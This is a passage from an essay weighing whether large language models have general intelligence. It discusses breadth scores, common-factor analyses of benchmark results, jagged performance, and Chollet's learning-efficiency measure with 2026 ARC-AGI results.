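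Their best example is a 2025 medical study in which models gave accurate answers even when key inputs were missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the test conditions. If a model reaches the right diagnosis when the scan is missing, its score doesn't measure skill at reading scans.

Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI automation will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Even if the estimate is right, AI could have general intelligence without producing much growth, as people did for most of history.

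People would pass some parts of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' test and fail others. They cope well with small changes. An adult who can work out the price of six apples can also do it for six pears, and a doctor who hasn't received the scan will ask for it. But quirks in the structure of a task can raise or lower human scores too, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems.

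Other requirements are too strict. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount the open mathematical problems that LLMs have solved because the solutions mostly search through and recombine existing techniques. Most professional mathematicians would fail by that standard. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thinks that most of what people do, including science, is interpolation, or filling in between things already known.

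Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that current systems have no persistent goals of their own. People do have them, so the standard is fair, but it isn't obvious that goals have anything to do with breadth. Chen and colleagues compare LLMs to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only ever answered questions. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that a generally intelligent system may have to form new goals in new situations. His point has some force for tasks that last for weeks, where nobody can specify every step in advance, but much less for proving a theorem or translating a contract.

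### Like behaviour from unlike processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that the same behaviour can come from quite different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. They could then do the same with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that they could reason flexibly about people.

The pigeons show that success at one task, even with new examples, is poor evidence of general ability. Chen and colleagues, however, rely on success at a great many tasks, so the pigeons alone don't refute their argument. Breadth built up one task at a time would undermine it, because that would be a collection of separate skills. Andrew Ng's remark that developers now add skills to LLMs one by one suggests that some of the breadth of current systems was built this way. Finding out how much requires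 testing systems on tasks for which nobody prepared them.

A more recent experiment, which Quattrociocchi co-authored, compared how people and LLMs judge the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models remained confident. The difference in criteria counts against the models only if general intelligence has to work as it does in humans, which Chen and colleagues deny. The misplaced confidence counts against them either way, because judging sources well includes recognising when the evidence is too thin. This is the most damaging part of the finding, but it is a fault in performance, and better training might remove it without making the models' process any more human.

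### What the training data might explain

An inference to the best explanation depends on how that explanation compares with its rivals, and an LLM's correct answers have a rival explanation that doesn't apply to people's. The LLM's training data may have contained the answer, or something close to it. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if the shopper knows that many people have spent a long time making imitation apples.

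Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how much difference this makes:

$$\frac{P(\text{ability} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{recall} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{ability})}{P(\text{recall})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{ability})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{recall})}$$

Suppose that an observer considers only these two explanations and initially thinks recall four times as likely as ability. The model then passes an exam that has been on the web for years. Ability and recall would each make a pass 90% likely, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 1:4. If the questions were instead unlike any published ones, recall would give only a 10% chance of passing. The last fraction would then be 9, and a pass would raise the odds to 9:4 and the probability of ability from 20% to 69%. For a human candidate, even a pass on the old exam would be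 evidence of ability, because nobody can memorise a large part of the web. It is therefore consistent to discount an LLM's result on an exam while treating a person's result on the same exam as impressive.

Some critics go further and hold that LLMs' behaviour can be explained without appealing to intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and LLMs as two black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, but engineers built LLMs to predict tokens, and he thinks this mechanism explains what they do. He argues that to establish artificial general intelligence, one would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain its behaviour.

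No machine could pass that test, since everything a machine does results from its mechanism. Vannacci says artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but by his test nobody could establish that a machine had it if they knew how the machine worked. Token prediction also accounts for right and wrong answers equally well, but any alternative to general ability has to explain why the answers are so often right, as recall does for some questions.

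Maudlin also argues that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible message, could pass any typed test without any intelligence. He is right that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence. But a table of replies to all messages of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, would need about $10^{470}$ entries. Maudlin grants that such a table would be larger than the visible universe and says that this doesn't affect the conceptual point. Size still matters for conclusions about real systems, because they are far too small to store a reply to every message and must work most of their replies out somehow.

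The evidence from new problems is mixed. A contributor to Leiter Reports points out that models won gold-medal scores on new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training by reinforcement learning, which is hard to describe as completing familiar text. But another contributor quotes a paper on AI-assisted solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People had announced solutions to four of these problems as new, then found that they repeated published work. Recall cannot explain the whole proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because no earlier proof existed, but it is unclear how much of the work Claude did.

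Training data can also explain particular failures. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, reports that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes decide for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, so those reasons are missing from the opinions a model learns from. As a reader replied, this looks more like ignorance than lack of intelligence. A person who had read only the opinions would make the same mistake.

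Salvaggio (2026) also argues, in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, that inferring thought from an LLM's language is circular. Developers train LLMs to produce language that people find thoughtful, so its thoughtful appearance is no longer evidence of thought. This objection seriously weakens the Turing test, the lowest tier of evidence, but it applies much less to computer-checked proofs, which are valid whatever the training rewarded. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

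### Ten areas and one score

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) list domains that others can use to check how broad a model is. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores. They take ten areas of ability from the theory and score each out of 10, so a perfect total is 100%.

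Each area's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for inducing a rule from examples, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning, and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule that changes. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned 7 of these 10 points, losing 2 on induction and 1 on adapting to the changing rule. The total score is the sum of the scores in all ten areas.

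| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-4 scored zero in four areas. GPT-5 scored zero in only one of these, long-term memory storage, which covers tasks such as recalling the plot of a film from last weekend or a correction the user made in an earlier session. Within other areas, GPT-5 earned none of the 4 points for avoiding invented facts, none of the 2 for visual reasoning, and no points on seven of the ten speed tests.

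Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness, so they recommend reporting all ten scores. The equal weights are a choice, and different graders may award different points. However, the areas come from existing psychology, so nobody can pick the favourable ones after seeing the results, an advantage that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits to the definition. The same paper observes that breadth here means coverage of the areas, and that the definition doesn't require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. Marcus co-wrote both the definition and the reply to Chen and colleagues, which cites the definition in support of robustness. But most of the 100 points are for ordinary tasks in familiar formats, although Hendrycks and colleagues do advise graders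 to rephrase questions in case a model has trained on them.

A score of 57% does not necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues, because the two papers measure against different standards. A score of 100% describes a highly proficient adult with mastery in all ten areas, and many people would fall short of that. Someone who could no longer form lasting memories would lose most or all of the points for storage, yet few people would say she had lost her general intelligence. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, makes a similar point by comparing LLMs to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. GPT-5's score shows that it fell well short of a well-educated adult with all the tested abilities. Whether its abilities were broad enough for general intelligence depends on a threshold that neither paper can derive from the scores.

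No 2026 model had an official score as of August that year, when the website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 would do better in a harness (the software around a model that manages its memory and tools), especially on memory, but strongly doubts that it would reach 100%. He also lists simple web navigation as a remaining weakness, though Claude Fable 5.2's reported score for operating a computer has since put that in doubt.

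A new score would also depend on what the grader counted as part of the system. A harness can save notes to a file and load them in the next session, which might raise the score for memory storage above zero if the grader counted the harness. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds of this kind, such as very long inputs and external search, "capability contortions" that mask a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, although they admit that a model's measured intelligence would then depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

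Burnell and colleagues also say that earlier efforts, including the work of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people and don't cover the whole of human cognition. They propose to give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and to report the share of people that a system outperforms in each of ten faculties. Systems would then be compared with real adults instead of an ideal one. However, the only profiles in the plan, published in March 2026, were of hypothetical systems.

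### The physical abilities left out

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. Sensory processing is one of the broad abilities in CHC theory, as Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, but the only senses Hendrycks and colleagues test are sight and hearing.

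Suppose a grader added four areas, for touch, smell, the sense of one's own movement, and psychomotor skill (the control of bodily movement). The maximum would rise from 100 points to 140. GPT-5 had no body and would presumably have scored nothing in these areas, so its score would fall from 57% to 41%. A system with full marks in the original ten areas, which counts as AGI under the present definition, would get 71%. A system that controls a robot would do somewhat better than one that doesn't. The humanoids that sorted car parts for Mercedes-Benz, for example, had some psychomotor skill, though in a very small range of movements.

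Equal weights are hard to defend here, since nobody becomes less intelligent by losing her sense of smell. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about movement, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking. But Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that they are inconsistent. They dismiss tasks involving the motor system as an "anthropocentric bias", yet they start from a common definition that is itself anthropocentric, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Chen and colleagues could reply that controlling a hand isn't a cognitive task. Burnell and colleagues would disagree, because they count motor movements among the outputs of one of their ten faculties.

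A breadth score cannot resolve this disagreement, because whoever draws up the list of domains has to resolve it first. The score is therefore a limited test of the argument from missing contact. If a lack of perception and action narrows what a system can do, the effect should be largest in the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. Their test does include some questions about the physical world, and GPT-5's results on them are mixed. It got full marks for common sense, which covers questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, but none for visual reasoning, which includes rotating shapes mentally and choosing the path that a zip should follow to close a suitcase. One would expect this pattern if text conveyed facts about objects but not skill with them. One would also expect it if developers had added image processing to a language model as an afterthought,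 which is how a computer-vision researcher on Leiter Reports explains similar failures.

### From what a system does to how it does it

Suppose two programs add numbers. One uses a memorised table of all sums up to 999 + 999, and the other adds digit by digit and carries. Their answers are identical on three-digit numbers, but a tester can tell them apart by trying 1,000 + 1. A third program converts the numbers to binary, adds them and converts the result back. Its answers will always match those of the digit-by-digit program, so a tester could tell those two apart only by their timing or internal states.

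Tests of breadth are good at detecting the first kind of difference if they go beyond what the system has practised. That is the kind that matters for how much a system can do, since a memorised table fails outside its range. The tests can't detect the second kind at all. This doesn't count against Chen and colleagues, who never claim that the mechanisms are alike. Burnell and colleagues say openly that their framework focuses on what a system accomplishes, "not on how it does so". *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) finds the same mistake on both sides of the public debate. Enthusiasts take broad performance as proof of human-like understanding, and sceptics take next-token prediction and the lack of a body as proof that there is no understanding at all.

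Evidence about how a system works has to come from inside it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence comes from scoring answers, representational evidence from identifying the information in a network's internal states, and mechanistic evidence from changing those states and seeing whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Mechanistic evidence is scarce but the strongest of the three, because a network may contain information it never uses. For LLMs without added tools, the best representational and mechanistic evidence concerns world models, which are internal representations of how some part of the world works. So far, this evidence covers only small domains, such as the positions on a game board.

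## Uneven abilities and the common factor behind them

Psychologists base the concept of "general intelligence" on correlations between abilities more than on the number of domains a person can handle. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the concept to Charles Spearman, who observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, will probably be better than average at picturing a rotated shape. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise in perfect step and 0 means that they don't tend to rise or fall together.

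The general factor, or *g*, is a single statistical dimension that summarises this tendency. According to Krakauer, it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, or spread, in people's scores. If AI models have a similar factor, a model that outperforms others on one task will probably outperform them on other tasks.

### What a common factor does and doesn't imply

Suppose that a group of people takes three tests, and that each pair of tests has the same correlation, $r$. The correlations form a matrix:

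$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & r & r \\ r & 1 & r \\ r & r & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix give the variance along each of three independent dimensions. They add up to 3, because each test contributes 1. Here the largest is $1 + 2r$ and the other two are $1 - r$. If $r$ is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so one factor explains 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. If $r$ is 0.4, they are 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the share falls to 60%.

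The share also depends on the number of tests. Ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.4 give a first factor that explains only 46% of the variance, while three uncorrelated tests still give one that explains 33%. The same percentage is therefore weaker evidence of a common factor when it comes from four or five tests than when it comes from a long battery.

A large first factor doesn't show that a single mental capacity produces the scores. Spearman thought that one did, and called it "mental energy". Krakauer contrasts this with Godfrey Thomson's theory that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. For example, suppose reading, calculation and memory are unrelated abilities, and people vary equally in each. One test draws equally on reading and calculation, another on reading and memory, and a third on calculation and memory. Any two tests share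 one of their two abilities, so they correlate at 0.5, and one factor explains 67% of the variance even though no ability contributes to all three tests.

A strong common factor also does not make anyone's abilities even. In the invented scores below, all the correlations are exactly 1, so one factor accounts for all the variation in them.

| Model | Text | Code | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 10 |
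| B | 60 | 65 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 75 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 85 | 40 |

Every model is 40 points worse on images than on text. If the examiners added 40 points to every image score, the profiles would become almost flat, but the correlations would stay the same. This is because a correlation depends only on how far each score lies from the average for that test. Factor analysis therefore cannot detect a weakness that all the models share.

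Real models show a similar pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology, in text and image versions. In one test, the model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 on one image version of this test and 0.99 when a text description accompanied the same images. Overall results on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, so models that did well on the benchmarks mostly did well on these tests too, although the models as a group did worse with images.

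### The common factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac treated 591 language models from Hugging Face, a public repository, like people taking an intelligence test. They analysed the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They had started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, partly by comparing names. Comparing names can't detect differently named models tuned from the same pre-trained network, so the 591 may be less independent than they appear. Most of the models were also small. Half had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, whereas GPT-3 already had about 175 billion.

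Krakauer studied 39 better-known models, all major releases from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor explained 90% of the variance in scores on these five. He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis on the four core benchmarks other than graduate-level science.

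| Test takers | Number | Tests | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in typical studies | varies | varies | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac's models | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer's models, all dates | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the last three rows as the "fall" in his title. He argues that companies at first all trained larger networks on more data, then began to specialise, for instance in long chains of reasoning or tool use.

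The final figure is weak evidence because it comes from only four models. To see what chance alone could produce, Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real connection between benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffle in twenty still produced a first factor of 64% or more. Chance would produce such a figure even more often with four models, and Krakauer accepts that he can't test the final figure.

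He has better evidence for a smaller decline, from 92% to 77%, between the two earlier periods on the five-benchmark set, with seven models in each period. The shuffling test confirms that both periods had a common factor, but it doesn't test whether the factor weakened. Part of the drop may also come from benchmarks that had become too easy. When every new model scores above 90% on school arithmetic, the few points that still separate them are largely luck, which doesn't correlate with skill on other tests.

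Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the common factor from the scores and correlating the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and he concludes that gains in one ability mean losses in others. But the subtraction itself produces most of this effect. Because the five tests contributed about equally to the common factor, each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, so the average correlation has to be close to −1/4, and it was −0.24. The pattern of positive and negative correlations is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests at least two clusters of skill.

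Other methods also show that a single number captures much of the difference in ability between models, but not all of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability score predicts benchmark results well. It also cites an analysis with a second dimension called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that was common in Claude models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks to a few skill-like factors. *JE-IRT* (2025) instead finds that differences between models spread over many dimensions. However, the number of dimensions it finds grows with the number the method allows, so the result may partly reflect the method.

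### Why the figures for models are too high

Steady progress can make unrelated abilities look connected. Suppose two companies each release one model a year. In the first year, one model scores 40 in coding and 50 in translation, and the other scores 50 and 40. Both companies' models then improve by 20 points a year on both tests. Within any one year, the model that is better at coding is worse at translation, so the correlation between the scores is −1. Across all six models from the first three years, it is 0.83. Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged five to fifteen together, they could find that reading ability rises with shoe size, because both increase with age.

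Krakauer estimated this effect by removing a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark. Release date alone explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on individual benchmarks. With the trend removed, the common factor fell from 90% to 77%. Some inflation may remain because progress has not been exactly linear, but release date alone is unlikely to explain a factor that large.

Shared training data has a similar effect. A person who spends ten years studying medicine has less time for law, but developers train a model on both at once. A model that learns more from the web improves at both. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the tests of ethics and law, health science, and miscellaneous knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more. The number of parameters also correlated with the general factor, at 0.54. Developers who tune their models for one well-known benchmark usually tune them for the others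 too, while people have much less chance to prepare for an intelligence test in this way.

Ilić and Gignac suggest two more reasons for the high correlations. Most of their tests were very long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. When they kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. Their battery also had no spatial tests, so it was more uniform than a full intelligence test. But even the verbal parts of a standard human test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

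These corrections leave a substantial common factor, but they make it doubtful that models are more "generally intelligent" than people in the psychologists' sense. That sense is also hard to apply to a single system, because a common factor describes differences within a group and doesn't measure how much any one member can do. A collection of pocket calculators, some with more digits than others, could show an almost perfect common factor across tests of addition, multiplication and division. Ilić and Gignac avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" for their factor. They say it may reflect achievement, or what the models have already learned, rather than an ability to deal with new problems.

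### Jagged ability

In The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "jagged intelligence", the unevenness of a single model's performance across tasks. This is compatible with an average correlation of 0.73, which comes from comparing models with one another. A model can be better than other models at both mathematics and reading and still fail at an easy problem after solving a hard one. Benchmarks also average over many questions, so scattered failures lower the score only slightly.

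One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis, yet several models did much worse when such details were added. Those models are now old, and such mistakes are a poor guide to current systems. Ethan Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". After a single request, the model used the code of two apps to work out how to control a tiny keyboard's lights and knob, then turned the keyboard into a game console. He calls it "almost" AGI, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual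 tasks on a computer, with some large gaps remaining.

Newer tests give a better idea of those gaps. Google DeepMind and the testing company Artificial Analysis built a benchmark of 200 tasks with help from experts in 83 professions. In one task, the system gets the plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building and has to find doors and windows that don't match. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met 56.6% of the harder requirements. The tasks would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requirements specialists would meet. It is still far below the same model's reported score for operating a computer.

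AI agents failed in stranger ways on everyday errands. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, which gives agents personal tasks in a simulated world of emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Across all agents, 79.5% of cases overlooked the need to collect a child from school, which few parents who could manage the rest of the task would forget. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one harness (the software around the model) and lost to it in another, so some of the unevenness comes from the combination of model and harness.

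### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think people should expect such profiles from AI. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI, which has a different design and history, "strange". AI can be superhuman at one task and fail at another that most people find easy. Strangeness is a matter of degree and can apply to a system's behavior or its internal workings.

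Unlike Legg and Hutter, Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject any single scale of intelligence, because other equally reasonable tasks and weights might rank the same systems differently. They conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. They also conclude that a high IQ score isn't proof of general intelligence, because the link between IQ puzzles and other abilities holds, at best, only in humans.

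The argument about weights is sound, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at something, it comes out ahead whatever the weights. In the breadth scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in all ten areas, so no choice of positive weights could reverse their order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that a single scale loses a great deal of information when abilities correlate weakly. Among language models they correlate strongly, so a single number ranks the models fairly well. It works much less well for comparing a model with a person, because each is far ahead of the other at some tasks and the result depends mostly on which tasks count for more.

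### How even human abilities are

The contrast between jagged machines and well-rounded people comes partly from how psychologists measure people. The designers of an intelligence test set the average person's score on every part to the same value, so the average profile is flat by definition. If machines' scores set the scale, people would look jagged, because they can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody counts this as evidence against their general intelligence.

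People's abilities are also less even than the word "general" suggests. Take people who score two standard deviations above average on one test, roughly the top 2%. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation with another test is 0.475, the middle of the human range, about one in seven will be below average on the other test. At 0.73, the average for Ilić and Gignac's models, about one in sixty would be. So a model's abilities, relative to other models, are more uniform than a person's are relative to other people, even if the correlations for models are somewhat inflated.

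People and models still differ in what they find difficult. In the box-searching test, Haznitrama and colleagues' eleven human participants mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and with a record of their moves they scored about 0.98. The models had the full record throughout, yet several scored close to zero on the harder image version. For most of the ten models, how hard a condition was for people was either unrelated or negatively related to how hard it was for the model. The exceptions were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose patterns of difficulty matched the human pattern about as well as people's patterns matched each other. The samples are small, but they give some reason to doubt that AI must become less like people as it improves.

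Many of the remaining weaknesses involve images and space, but gaps in the training data, rather than a lack of physical experience, may explain some of them. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, published in April, as finding that a leading model read analog clocks correctly only about half the time. Photographs of clocks on the web tend to show the same few times, such as ten past ten, so a model trained on them gets very few examples of a time like twenty to four. Training on more varied photographs might fix the problem without giving the model any physical experience of clocks.

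## Generality as efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If more varied photographs taught a model to read clocks as well as people do, a test of breadth would give both the same score, even though the model had needed far more examples. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should capture this difference.

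Efficiency matters for premise 1 too, because its standard is what one person could learn within a working life. A system that needed ten thousand years of practice to master each occupation would fall short of that standard, even if it could eventually master them all.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet starts from skill that involves no intelligence. Imagine a program that stores millions of situations from a video game, each with a good action, and handles a new situation by finding the most similar one in its store. With unlimited practice data this program could play any video game very well, but nothing it had stored would help it with a different game. Developers can "buy" skill in this way with training data, or by building in knowledge of the task, so a measure of intelligence has to allow for both. In simplified form, each task contributes

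$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and a system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in its scope.

The scope is the set of tasks that count, each with a value. Chollet chooses tasks that matter to people and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale. But he doesn't regard the range of tasks people can do well as universal. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next.

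Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts learning it. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so a system that knows a lot of French history is barely penalized for it when it learns a card game.

Generalisation difficulty is high when the simplest behaviour that worked in training is far from what the test requires. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "no" and 0.15 labelled "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "yes if above zero", but this rule fails if the label for −0.1 turns out to be "yes". A learner that had kept both points and used the label of the nearer one would have been right.

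The full version measures these quantities by program length. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long. If a programmer could use everything in the untrained system and would need 70 more bits to write the program, the system's priors are 0.3. If she could also use the simplest rule that fits the training examples and would still need 40 bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.4.

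Counting examples instead of bits is cruder but makes the effect easy to see. Two learners both reach a skill of 0.9 at a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with knowledge worth five examples. One of them needs 10 examples, the other 10,000:

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{5 + 10} = 0.036 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.9 \times 0.6}{5 + 10{,}000} = 0.000054$$

The fast learner scores 667 times as much, although both would get the same exam mark. If its developers had built in knowledge equivalent to 9,995 examples instead of five, its denominator would also be 10,005. It would then score lower than the other learner, because Chollet measures generalisation difficulty relative to what the developers put into the system, and the task would no longer be very new to it.

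Nobody can compute the exact measure, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests and accepts that other definitions may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. The doubt seems right, since an elderly judge may be slow to pick up new skills and still show great intelligence in her decisions. Efficiency still matters for the narrower question of how much a system could learn to do.

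### From puzzles to games

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after". The test-taker has to work out the rule and construct the "after" grid for a new "before" grid, including choosing its size. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it meets a red obstacle and bounces off. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", a set of assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and simple geometry that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. They use no language or learned symbols such as arrows.

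The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests. According to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the second version, ARC-AGI-2, kept the grids but made the rules harder. A puzzle may involve several rules applied in sequence, or shapes used as symbols whose meaning the test-taker must infer. People take about five minutes on one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version.

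ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Players have to work out what the keys do, which object they control and what counts as winning. A model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. To check that two games were different, the designers asked whether one program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

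Unlike the older puzzles, the ARC-AGI-3 games test whether a player can seek information, because pressing keys is the only way to find out how a game works. The Yale Review describes people as active seekers of information and contrasts them with passive predictors of tokens.

The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions by the typical successful person}}{\text{actions by the AI system}}\right)^2$$

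The "typical successful person" is the median among people who finished the level. If that person needed 10 actions, a system scores 25% if it takes 20 actions and 1% if it takes 100. The score has a cap slightly above 100%. Later levels carry more weight, so a system that completes only the first three of five levels can get at most 40% for the game. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

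The foundation reports that people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two out of ten members of the public finished each one. An ordinary person would therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the estimate is at least consistent with how the foundation selected the games.

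### The results of 2026

The winning team in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition, which tightly limited computing, scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for that model in July. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster.

| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
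| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider's | 99.9% |

The top score at release was originally reported as lower. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave it as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, when the foundation was comparing models with the second-best of ten players. The foundation's April paper instead compares them with the median successful player, and lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. All these scores come from the semi-private games, which the foundation keeps off the web but must send to the companies' servers during a test.

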